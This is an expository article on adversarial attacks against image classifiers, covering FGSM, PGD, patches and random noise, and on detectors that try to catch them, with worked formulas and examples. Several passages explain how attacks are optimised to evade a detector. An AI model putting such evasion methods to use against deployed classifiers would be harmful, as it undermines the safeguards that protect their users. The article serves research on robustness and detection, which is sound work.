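# Adversarial patches, random noise and detectors built for gradient-based attacks

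## Adversarial examples, patches, random noise and activations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. Around 2014, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate image-recognition network misclassify an image. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the term to that discovery. Attackers, who in practice are mostly researchers, have since found other ways to alter an image, such as adding a printed sticker with a computed pattern. Other researchers have built detectors, which are procedures that label an input clean or adversarial. Many detectors rely on traces that an attack leaves inside the network, so it matters how each kind of attack changes the image.

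### Classifiers, layers and activations

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the label from these numbers in stages called layers. Serban and colleagues write a three-layer network as f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))), where the first layer operates on the pixels and each later layer operates on the output of the one before. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Many detectors use activations because anyone with access to the network can read them for any image.

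The final layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest number.

Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right class. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

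### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms commonly used to measure its size.

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, where a pixel counts once if any of its three colours has changed. A limit on L0 restricts how many pixels change and leaves the strength of each change free.
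- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on L2 restricts the total, and the attacker may spend it on large changes at a few pixels or on tiny changes everywhere.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A limit on L-infinity holds every pixel to the same maximum and leaves the number of changed pixels free.

The three can disagree about which of two changes is the larger. Shift every value in a 224-by-224 image by 0.01, and L0 is 50,176, L-infinity is 0.01 and L2 is about 3.9. Now turn one pixel from black to white instead: L0 is 1, L-infinity is 1 and L2 is about 1.7. By L2 the white dot is the smaller change, while by L-infinity it is a hundred times larger. (None of the norms is a perfect measure of what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner say themselves.)

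### Gradient-based attacks

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each value. Every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss. FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier on images of handwritten digits to 99.9%. The same researchers showed an example in which an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to make a larger network misclassify an ordinary photograph.

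Goodfellow and colleagues use linearity to explain why such small changes are enough. If a unit in a network has n inputs whose weights have average size m, and every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the unit's output grows by ε · m · n. Because n is very large, even a tiny ε can change the output substantially. If the inputs shift by ε in random directions instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. For 150,528 inputs with weights of equal size, the aligned shift therefore has nearly 390 times the effect of a typical random one. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the reasoning to carry over.

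Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the signed step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in this form:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed range. For an L-infinity limit, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest edge of the range. An attacker can also run the procedure many times, starting each run from a random point inside the range. Mądry and colleagues did so from 100,000 starting points for each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

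The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attacks search for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. They minimise a term for the size of the change together with a term for the prediction, and each version uses a different norm to measure that size.

### Adversarial patches

A patch drops the demand that the change be small. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced one part of the image outright and left the rest alone. In symbols:

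x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p

The mask m is the same size as the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, p is the pattern, and the multiplication is entrywise. The image keeps its original pixels where the mask is zero, and the pattern can take any valid pixel value where the mask is one. The patches in *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) measure 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area.

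To find p, the attacker places a starting pattern at a random position on a training image, often with a random rotation or scaling, computes the loss for the label the patch is meant to produce, and adjusts the pattern along the gradient to make that label more probable. The attacker then repeats this with other images and positions. Brown and colleagues define p as the pattern that maximises the average log-probability of the target label over images, positions and transformations. Pintor and colleagues used only 20 training images per patch but went through them 5,000 times, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. Because the pattern is optimised over many images, it cannot depend on the details of any one of them, and an attacker can apply it to images that were not used to make it.

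Patches are also usually made using gradients, so "gradient-based attack" is a loose name. By convention, it refers to attacks that use small perturbations spread across the image. The perturbation caused by a patch is m * (p - x), which depends on the original image x, so the same patch produces a different perturbation on each image.

### Random noise

Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model. Gaussian noise adds to each value in the image a separate draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of the curve sets the typical size of the change. Uniform noise draws each change from the interval between −a and a, with all values equally likely, so the L-infinity norm of the noise never exceeds a. Salt-and-pepper noise picks a set share of the pixels at random and turns each one fully black or fully white. Values that fall outside the image's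 range are set to the nearest permitted value. Heavy noise causes mistakes because it makes images harder to classify, but it is not chosen to cause them.

| | Which pixels change | By how much | Does the model guide the change? | Does one pattern serve many images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attack | Usually all | Slightly, within a set limit | Yes, through its gradient | Usually not; each image gets its own |
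| Adversarial patch | Those in one small region | Without limit inside the region | Yes, usually through its gradient | Usually yes |
| Random noise | All, or a random share for salt-and-pepper | As the distribution dictates | No | It could, but a fresh draw per image is usual |

### Cases on the boundary

Some perturbations combine entries from different rows of the table. These help experimenters identify which property causes an effect.

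A universal perturbation changes every pixel slightly, like an ordinary gradient-based attack, but a single pattern works on most images, like a patch. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of images, adding the smallest extra change that would alter each image's label, and projecting the running total back within a norm limit. One pattern with an L2 norm of 2,000, where a typical image has a norm of about 50,000, changed the label of 85% of test images. Random vectors of the same length changed 10%. The researchers also tested a borderline case between guided and random. They collected the directions in which individual images are most easily fooled, found the 100 directions that best summarise them, and drew a random vector from the space those 100 span. This vector fooled the model on nearly 38%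 of images. It does not meet the definition of random noise, because the distribution it was drawn from depended on the model, and the gap between 10% and 38% suggests that the definition is right to exclude it.

At the other extreme, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel per image (an L0 of 1) by any amount. Their method, differential evolution, keeps 400 candidate changes, forms new candidates by combining old ones at random, and retains a new candidate only when it beats its parent. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. On a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network. Random one-pixel changes succeeded on 16% to 50%, although this control also used the model, to pick the best of 100 tries per image. On the cleaner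 original test set, the attack's success rate fell to between 23% and 35%. Geometrically, the changed pixel is a very small patch, but it lacks the reusability that makes most patches practical because it is chosen for one image.

A noise patch has the same mask as an adversarial patch but contains random pixels instead of an optimised pattern. Comparing the two separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. An adversarial patch can also start as a noise patch, and *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes optimisation runs that begin from uniform or Gaussian noise. Pintor and colleagues tested both kinds on 127 classifiers. A classifier's accuracy with random patches closely tracked its accuracy on clean images, but the relation was weaker with optimised patches. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme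 on models with hidden backdoors, compares optimised patches with uniform noise and plain black ones. In the background of a scene, the noise and black patches had no effect at any size. In the foreground, both had some effect, black more than noise, but optimised patches always had a larger one. A detector that reacts to a control patch in the foreground may therefore be reacting to the obstruction.

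The last case that is hard to classify is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which searches at random and keeps only the changes that work. It starts with random stripes, then picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours to the edge of the permitted range, and queries the model for its scores. It keeps the square only if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. It repeats these steps with progressively smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out. The attack uses no gradients, so under a strict definition it is not gradient-based. It is not random noise either, because the model's scores determine which squares are kept, and a footnote in the paper distinguishes the procedure from plain random sampling. The resulting perturbation is small and covers the whole image, much like one produced by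 PGD.

Random search can also produce concentrated changes. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to make patches and to alter scattered pixels, and raised one network's error to 98.2% by changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each image. How an attacker finds a perturbation is thus separate from what shape it has. A detector that receives only the finished image can respond only to the changes the search left in it.

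### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and four adversarial images score 0.4, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9.

The detector flags three of the four adversarial images, so its true positive rate, or recall, is 75%. It also flags two of the five clean images, so its false positive rate is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, which is three of five, or 60%.

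AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give adversarial inputs lower scores than clean ones, which can happen when the attack is unlike those the detector was built for.

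Comparisons of published precision and AUROC figures can mislead. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If there were 500 clean images instead of five, spread over the same scores, the detector would raise 200 false alarms while catching the same three attacks. Precision would drop to about 1.5%, and the other figures would not change. AUROC can overstate how well a detector works in use. If a new kind of attack produces scores that all lie above the clean ones but below the old threshold, AUROC is perfect but the detector catches none of the attacks.

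This section examines the claim that small, spread-out gradient-based perturbations, adversarial patches and random noise change a network's activations in different ways, so a detector tuned to one may miss or misclassify the others.

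## How detectors decide, and two meanings of "outlier"

Detectors differ in how they compute an input's score, and in the data their builders use to set the weights and the threshold. A builder who has examples of an attack can fit a rule that separates them from clean images, while one who has only clean images can fit a description of what is normal and flag whatever falls outside it. Several well-known detectors combine the two approaches, so you often can't predict from the scoring formula alone how a detector will handle an unfamiliar perturbation.

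### A classifier on the hidden layers

The most direct design is a second network that learns to recognise attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to an inner layer of an image classifier. The small network takes the layer's activations as its input and outputs p, an estimate of the probability that the image is adversarial. The researchers ran one chosen attack on every training image, which gave them one adversarial image (label 1) for each clean one (label 0). They then froze the classifier and trained the detector to minimise the cross-entropy:

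loss = −y · log(p) − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is the label. An adversarial image that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets p = 0.1 adds 2.3.

This loss does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation, so the detector can learn any pattern in the activations that separates the two groups. The design therefore relies on the chosen attack leaving a regular trace and on later attacks leaving much the same one. Metzen and colleagues did not take this regularity for granted. Universal perturbations show that one pattern can fool a network on many images, but perturbations computed separately for each image might still have little in common. On CIFAR-10 they had enough in common for the detector to work, and a detector trained on one attack also worked on similar and weaker ones. For DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest class boundary and stops once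 it has crossed, the researchers attached the detector to a deeper layer than for the other attacks. The most useful trace may therefore not always be in the same layer, even among gradient-based attacks.

An attack can be weaker without having a smaller ε. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar detector that failed when the test ε differed from the training ε, especially when the test ε was smaller.

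An attacker who has access to the detector can also optimise against it. Metzen and colleagues built such an attack by replacing the classifier's loss with a mixture:

(1 − σ) · (classifier's loss) + σ · (detector's loss)

The attacker raises this sum, and σ sets how much weight is given to fooling the detector. To harden the detector, the researchers generated such attacks throughout its training, drawing σ at random between 0 and 1. This gives the detector a wider range of examples, but all of them are still small changes within the same per-pixel limit.

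### Distance from the clean classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from clean data instead. For a given layer, they compute the average activations μ_c of the training images in each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each activation varies around its class average and how the activations vary together. A new image x with activations f(x) gets the score

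M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread. If we ignore correlations between activations, a shift of 5 in one activation adds 0.25 to the squared distance when that activation typically varies by 10 around its class average, but 100 when it typically varies by 0.5. The maximum selects the nearest class, so a very negative score means that the image is far from all of them.

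The method assumes that each class's activations form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues motivate this by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer. That makes the assumption plausible for a network with a softmax output, but doesn't prove it. The method also assumes that a perturbation moves the activations away from every cloud. An attack that moves them well inside the wrong class's cloud would be misclassified but still get a normal score.

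Lee and colleagues add two refinements. They shift the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x)), and score the shifted version, because this separated normal from abnormal inputs more clearly in their experiments. They also compute a score M_ℓ at every layer ℓ and take the sum, weighted by α_ℓ. In a test of detecting photographs of house numbers from a CIFAR-10 network's activations, the plain distance caught 54.5% of them at a threshold that kept 95% of the normal images. With both refinements, it caught 96.4%.

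The layer weights come from logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per input. For adversarial detection, the regression trains on both clean and adversarial images. The weights therefore depend on the attack that supplied the adversarial images, although the distances describe clean data. Lee and colleagues report that a detector tuned on FGSM also caught repeated FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, which are all gradient-based attacks.

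### Neighbourhoods

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, describes the geometry around a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The idea draws on what Serban and colleagues call the manifold assumption: meaningful inputs occupy thin surfaces within the huge space of possible pixel values, and most of the space holds no valid images. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block, eight times as many. LID estimates the exponent, 2 for the sheet and 3 for the block, from the distances r_1 to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

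LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

The formula gives about 1.7 when the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 8.5 when they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. A high value means that the point has no close neighbours and is roughly equally far from its nearest ones, as one would expect of a point that has left the surface.

The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the LID. Remoteness can still affect LID, because the neighbours of a very remote point all lie at nearly the same distance from it. The detector computes one LID value per layer, using 20 neighbours in the original set-up, and again combines the layers with a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images.

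*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier detector that combines two measurements in the same way. The first is how densely the predicted class's training images cluster around the input in the network's last hidden layer. The second is how much the output varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units. Low density and high variation both count as signs of an attack.

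### Changing the input and comparing the outputs

Some detectors ignore where the activations lie and test how stable the prediction is. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify the image in several ways, for instance by using fewer colour levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its surroundings. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities and s is one of the simplifications, the score is

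score(x) = max over s of ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a clean image has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and they become 0.88 and 0.12 after smoothing. Its score is 0.04. If an adversarial image goes from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.3, its score is 1.

The assumption is that squeezing destroys the fine detail an attack depends on but preserves the real content. This is reasonable for small perturbations. Reducing each colour from 256 levels to 16 leaves the levels about 0.067 apart, so a value shifted by 0.007 would round to the same level about nine times in ten. The median filter likewise removes an isolated altered pixel. Neither argument works for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, because its values can differ from the original ones by far more than one colour level, and a small filter window in the middle of the patch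 contains only patch pixels. If the patch still produces the wrong label after squeezing, the outputs before and after squeezing agree and the score is low.

Other tests add random noise to the input. In *The Odds Are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) compare the network's raw class scores F before and after. For an image with predicted label y, and for every other class z, they compute

g_z(x) = average over noise η of [ (F_z(x + η) − F_y(x + η)) − (F_z(x) − F_y(x)) ]

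A large value means that noise raises the score of class z relative to that of the predicted class. The detector standardises each value using the mean and spread found on clean images with the same pair of classes, and flags the image if the largest result passes a threshold. Suppose an attack makes the model classify a cat as a dog. If the attack relies on a precise arrangement of small changes, noise disrupts the arrangement and the cat score recovers. Noise may not so easily disrupt an attack optimised to survive rotation, scaling and changes of position, as patches often are.

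Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combine a noise test with a gradient test. They expect the prediction on a clean image to withstand random noise but to change after a few gradient steps. An image fails if noise changes the output too much or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. Evading both tests is harder than evading one because pushing an image deep enough into the wrong class to withstand noise also increases the number of steps the gradient attack needs to move it out.

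### Testing a batch

Recent statistical detectors test inputs in groups. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images Y with a reference set of clean images X, using activations from the layer before the output.

Variance discrepancy, or VD, compares how spread out the two sets are. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two sets of activations. With the Gaussian kernel that the researchers use, the similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The spread V of a set is therefore 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and

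VD = (V(X) − V(Y))²

Because VD squares the difference, it can rise when a batch is either more tightly clustered or more scattered than clean data.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, or PCD, measures local instability. It adds Gaussian noise to each image 200 times, records the resulting variation in activations as a covariance matrix, and compares the matrices from the batch with those from the clean set. Zhou and colleagues used an artificial two-dimensional problem to separate the effects of spread and distance from the decision boundary. Spreading the batch out at a fixed distance from the boundary raised VD from 0.0035 to 0.2178 and left PCD at zero. Moving the batch towards the boundary without changing its spread raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and hardly changed VD.

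USAD puts the two values in a vector t and computes tᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ t, where the matrix Σ_A describes how VD and PCD vary together when both sets are clean. This is the Mahalanobis formula again, applied to test statistics. A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the images of X and Y, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the combined value each time. USAD raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, which limits false alarms on clean batches to 5%.

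USAD needs no attack examples, but its two components still reflect expectations about attacks. PCD is based on the idea that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary. The gradient test of Hu and colleagues is based on almost the opposite idea, that some adversarial images lie unusually far from one. Both ideas can be true of different attacks, since DeepFool stops just past the boundary while a long run of PGD can continue well beyond it.

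A detector that tests images in batches can combine evidence that would be too weak in a single image. On CIFAR-10, USAD detected 100% of batches of ten adversarial images made with PGD at an ε of 4/255. An attacker who also optimised against the test cut this to 82%, and cut the rate for VD alone from 100% to 19%. Mixing in clean images is a bigger problem. When only 1% of a batch of 1,000 images was adversarial, USAD raised an alarm 6.7% of the time, barely above its permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, even with a larger ε of 8/255.

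### Two meanings of "outlier"

Researchers who call a patched image an outlier may mean that its activations are far from those of clean images, or that they are far from those of the attacks used to train the detector. A perturbation can be an outlier in one sense, both or neither. A one-class detector catches an input more easily when it is far from clean data, while a supervised detector may miss an input that is far from its training attacks.

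An example with only two activations shows the difference. Suppose clean images have standard normal activations, centred on (0, 0) with a spread of 1 in each direction, and gradient-based attacks have the same spread but are centred on (3, 0). A supervised detector trained on these two groups is a linear probe, which separates them with a straight line. It flags any input whose first activation is above 1.5, halfway between the two centres. A one-class detector flags any input more than 2.5 from the origin, in any direction.

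| Input | Activations | Distance from origin | Linear probe | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training attack | (3, 0) | 3 | Flags | Flags |
| Patch | (0, 8) | 8 | Misses | Flags |
| Another patch | (8, 0) | 8 | Flags | Flags |
| Fainter attack | (1, 0) | 1 | Misses | Misses |
| Weak noise | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | Does not flag | Does not flag |
| Strong noise | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Flags | Flags |

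The probe catches 93% of the attacks it was built for, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. The distance test catches 75% of them, with a false positive rate of 4.4%. The probe does better on these attacks because it ignores the second coordinate, which contains no information about them. The patch at (0, 8) changes only that coordinate, so the probe misses it, even though the patch is by far the most abnormal input near the vertical axis.

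The patch at (8, 0) is also far from the training attacks, 5 units from their centre, but the probe flags it easily. A supervised detector flags a new perturbation if it moves the activations far enough in a direction the detector uses to cross the threshold, so distance from the training attacks does not defeat the detector by itself. The fainter attack moves the activations in the right direction but not far enough, like the small-ε attacks that escaped the detector in the 2019 review.

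The Mahalanobis detector can behave like either one. Suppose the two coordinates are distances measured at two different layers, and the detector's score is α₁ · x₁² + α₂ · x₂². Fitting the weights by logistic regression on clean images and attacks centred on (3, 0) would set α₂ close to zero, because the second layer doesn't help to separate them. Lee and colleagues present such near-zero weights as an advantage because they stop uninformative layers from spoiling the result. But with α₂ at zero, the patch at (0, 8) scores zero, lower than practically every clean image. With equal weights, it would tie with the patch at (8, 0) for the highest score in the table.

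In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina object to training on attacks because attackers can vary their methods. They argue that detection is therefore an open-set problem, in which the detector must handle categories absent from its training data. They replaced the logistic regressions in LID and the Mahalanobis detector with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean data only. With a few hundred clean images for fitting, both detectors scored AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, close to chance. Ten times as much clean data brought the Mahalanobis version back to between 0.83 and 0.90, so the missing attack examples weren't the only cause of the low scores. LID stayed near chance on the gradient-based attacks.

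Their own detector also uses only clean data. It multiplies the activations by eight random matrices, each typically reducing 512 numbers to 16, and finds the nearest class average in each reduced version. It flags the image if too few of the eight results agree on a class. The assumption is that an attack corrupts some features more than others, so the predicted class depends on which features each matrix emphasises.

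One-class detection has its own weakness, because a gradient-based attack may not be an outlier from clean data. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examine methods that flag an input when its score s(x) falls below a threshold τ. Most of these methods are meant to find images of unfamiliar things, but an adversarial image of a cat still shows a cat, as images in the training data do, because the attacker limits the perturbation to preserve the content. Lorenz and colleagues compare 16 detectors and credit only two, including the Mahalanobis detector, with even partial robustness to such attacks.

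### Whether noise should count as an attack

Both detectors in the two-dimensional example flag the strong noise at (2, 2). Whether that is a success depends on the detector's purpose. If the noise leaves the label unchanged, nobody has attacked the classifier, and a detector meant to catch attacks has raised a false alarm. If the noise causes a mistake, a warning could be useful, even if the noise came from a faulty camera. An operator who wants to know about every unusual image might welcome the alarm in either case.

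Published protocols differ in how they treat noisy images. Feinman and colleagues added noise of about the same size as the adversarial perturbations to copies of their clean images, and gave these copies the same label as the clean images. Ma and colleagues did the same for LID. The noisy copies stop the detector from simply learning whether an image has changed. To separate the two groups, the regression must use a property that adversarial perturbations have and random noise of similar size lacks. Lee and colleagues say they chose layer weights in a similar way to the LID work, but their description of the method does not specify a label for noisy images.

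Drenkow and colleagues treat noise as an attack, alongside FGSM, PGD and C&W. They score only pairs in which the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly, so the test excludes noisy images that the network still classifies correctly. The noisy images that remain are not a typical sample, since either the noise was strong or the image was already easy to misclassify.

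How researchers count noisy images can change a detector's score a great deal. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 adversarial images, 5 of 100 clean ones and 60 of 100 noisy ones. If the noisy images count as clean, its recall is 95% and its false positive rate is 32.5%. If they count as attacks, its recall is 77.5% and its false positive rate is 5%. If they are left out, its recall is 95% and its false positive rate is 5%.

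AUROC has the same problem. An AUROC of 0.5 for noise against clean images is a failure under the protocol of Drenkow and colleagues, but it is the intended result for a detector trained like Feinman's or Ma's, because the training data put noisy and clean images in the same class. That such a detector "misses" random noise is therefore no evidence that it will miss patches.

USAD tests whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, so a harmless difference can also set it off, as Zhou and colleagues point out. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean images of the same ten classes, VD flagged 9.75% of the batches and PCD 7.77%, although nobody had altered the images and the nominal limit was 5%. With the thresholds raised until each flagged only 1% of these batches, both still caught more than 99% of batches attacked with PGD at an ε of 4/255. The higher thresholds worked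 because those attacks changed the activations far more than the new photographs did. A fainter attack, or a stronger but harmless change such as heavy noise, would make the two harder to tell apart.

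## What gradient-based perturbations and random noise do to activations

The detectors of Feinman and Ma rely on attacks having a different effect from random noise of the same size. The difference varies with the weights but is large, mostly because small changes aligned with the weights add up while random ones largely cancel, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued.

### A single weighted sum

Take a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

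s(x) = w · x = Σ w_i x_i

A two-class linear classifier picks a class by the sign of a linear score with weights w. Adding a perturbation δ to any image changes the score by w · δ.

The gradient of s with respect to the pixels is simply w, so a signed gradient step changes pixel value i by ε · sign(w_i), which adds ε · |w_i| to the score:

change from a signed step = ε · Σ |w_i|

If independent coin tosses set the signs instead, the average change is zero. The variances of the terms, ε² w_i² each, add up, so

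standard deviation of the change from random signs = ε · √(Σ w_i²)

Both perturbations change every value by exactly ε and differ only in the signs of those changes, so they have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

A 224-by-224 colour image has d = 150,528 values. With ε at 8/255, a common limit in published attacks, both perturbations have an L2 norm of ε√d, or about 12.2. Suppose the weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average size of a weight is then about 0.008, the sum of the |w_i| is about 1,201, and the L2 norm of w is about 3.88. The signed step moves the score by 37.7, about 310 times as far as a typical noise draw, which moves it by 0.12. This ratio doesn't depend on ε or the standard deviation, since both cancel.

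If the clean image has a score of 5, random signs at this ε would change the predicted class only in a draw 41 standard deviations from the mean, so an attacker gains nothing by drawing again. A signed step needs an ε of only 0.0042 to bring the score to zero, about one level of an 8-bit colour value. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a formula for the signed perturbation that turns the score into its exact opposite. Simplified, it is

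x' = x − 2 · (w · x) · sign(w) / Σ |w_i|

In the example, this shifts each value by 0.0083, or about two levels.

A typical noise draw is within about 0.15 degrees of being perpendicular to w, so almost none of it changes the score. The signed step is about 37 degrees from w. A perturbation of the same L2 norm pointing exactly along w would move the score further than the signed step, 388 times as far as typical noise, but it would have to exceed ε at some pixels.

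The figure of 310 assumes bell-shaped weights. In general, the ratio is the L1 norm of w (the sum of the |w_i|) divided by its L2 norm, which can be anything from 1 to √d. If the score used only 100 pixels, all with equal weight, the ratio would be 10. The calculation also assumes that each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. Noise in smooth blotches could line up with smooth patterns in the weights and have a larger effect. The choice of noise matters too: uniform noise between −ε and ε has an L2 norm of only about 7, which widens the gap to about 536. (The same sum applies to a patch, with fewer terms and larger changes.)

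If random noise hardly moves a network's scores, training on noisy images should do little to protect it from attacks of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Without special training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. The error rate was 86.2% after training on images with random ±ε changes, 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and 17.9% after training on FGSM images.

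### Curved boundaries

A deep network's scores are not linear, so the boundary between two classes can bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much it can bend before the argument fails. For a given image, they take the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, ‖r*‖₂. They then find how far one must move in a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the label changes.

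They also treat the cases in between. They choose a random subspace of m dimensions and look for the shortest label-changing perturbation r_S inside it. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack. The result is

‖r_S‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂

To fool the network, noise in a single random direction (m = 1) must be about √d times as long as the shortest attack, where d is the number of input dimensions. For the ImageNet photographs tested, that is roughly 400 times. If the perturbation is instead optimized within a random subspace whose dimension m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random, with a little guidance, and still fool the network without being conspicuous.

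For linear classifiers, the formula holds with high probability, up to constants that depend on m but not on the size of the image. The constants are close to 1 when m is in the hundreds. They cover a wider range when m = 1, because some random directions point more towards the boundary and others run almost parallel to it.

For other classifiers, the proof requires nearly flat boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The smallest such ball must have a radius at least 5d/m times the image's distance from the boundary, and somewhat more once the constants are included. For the 224-by-224 image, the radius must be more than 750,000 times the distance for pure noise, but only about 500 times if m is 1% of d. The condition is stricter for pure noise because noise must move the image so far to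 reach the boundary that even a slight bend matters.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four combinations of network and data, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces from the full d dimensions down to 1% of them, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. These averages do not cover pure noise (m = 1), for which they show an example where clearly visible noise makes the network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke. They also estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices and found the boundaries flat enough for the formula to apply when m is about d/1000. The evidence for a factor of √d is weaker for pure noise than for noise with some guidance.

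### Attacks as ordinary errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the same geometry but stress what attacks and noise have in common. Consider an image at some distance from a flat boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. However many pixels the image has, the part of the noise that points at the boundary follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the noise causes an error with probability μ, the distance must be

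distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, over 20 times as far. An attack that finds the error at 0.23 can look uncanny, but the 1% error rate under noise already implies that the error is there.

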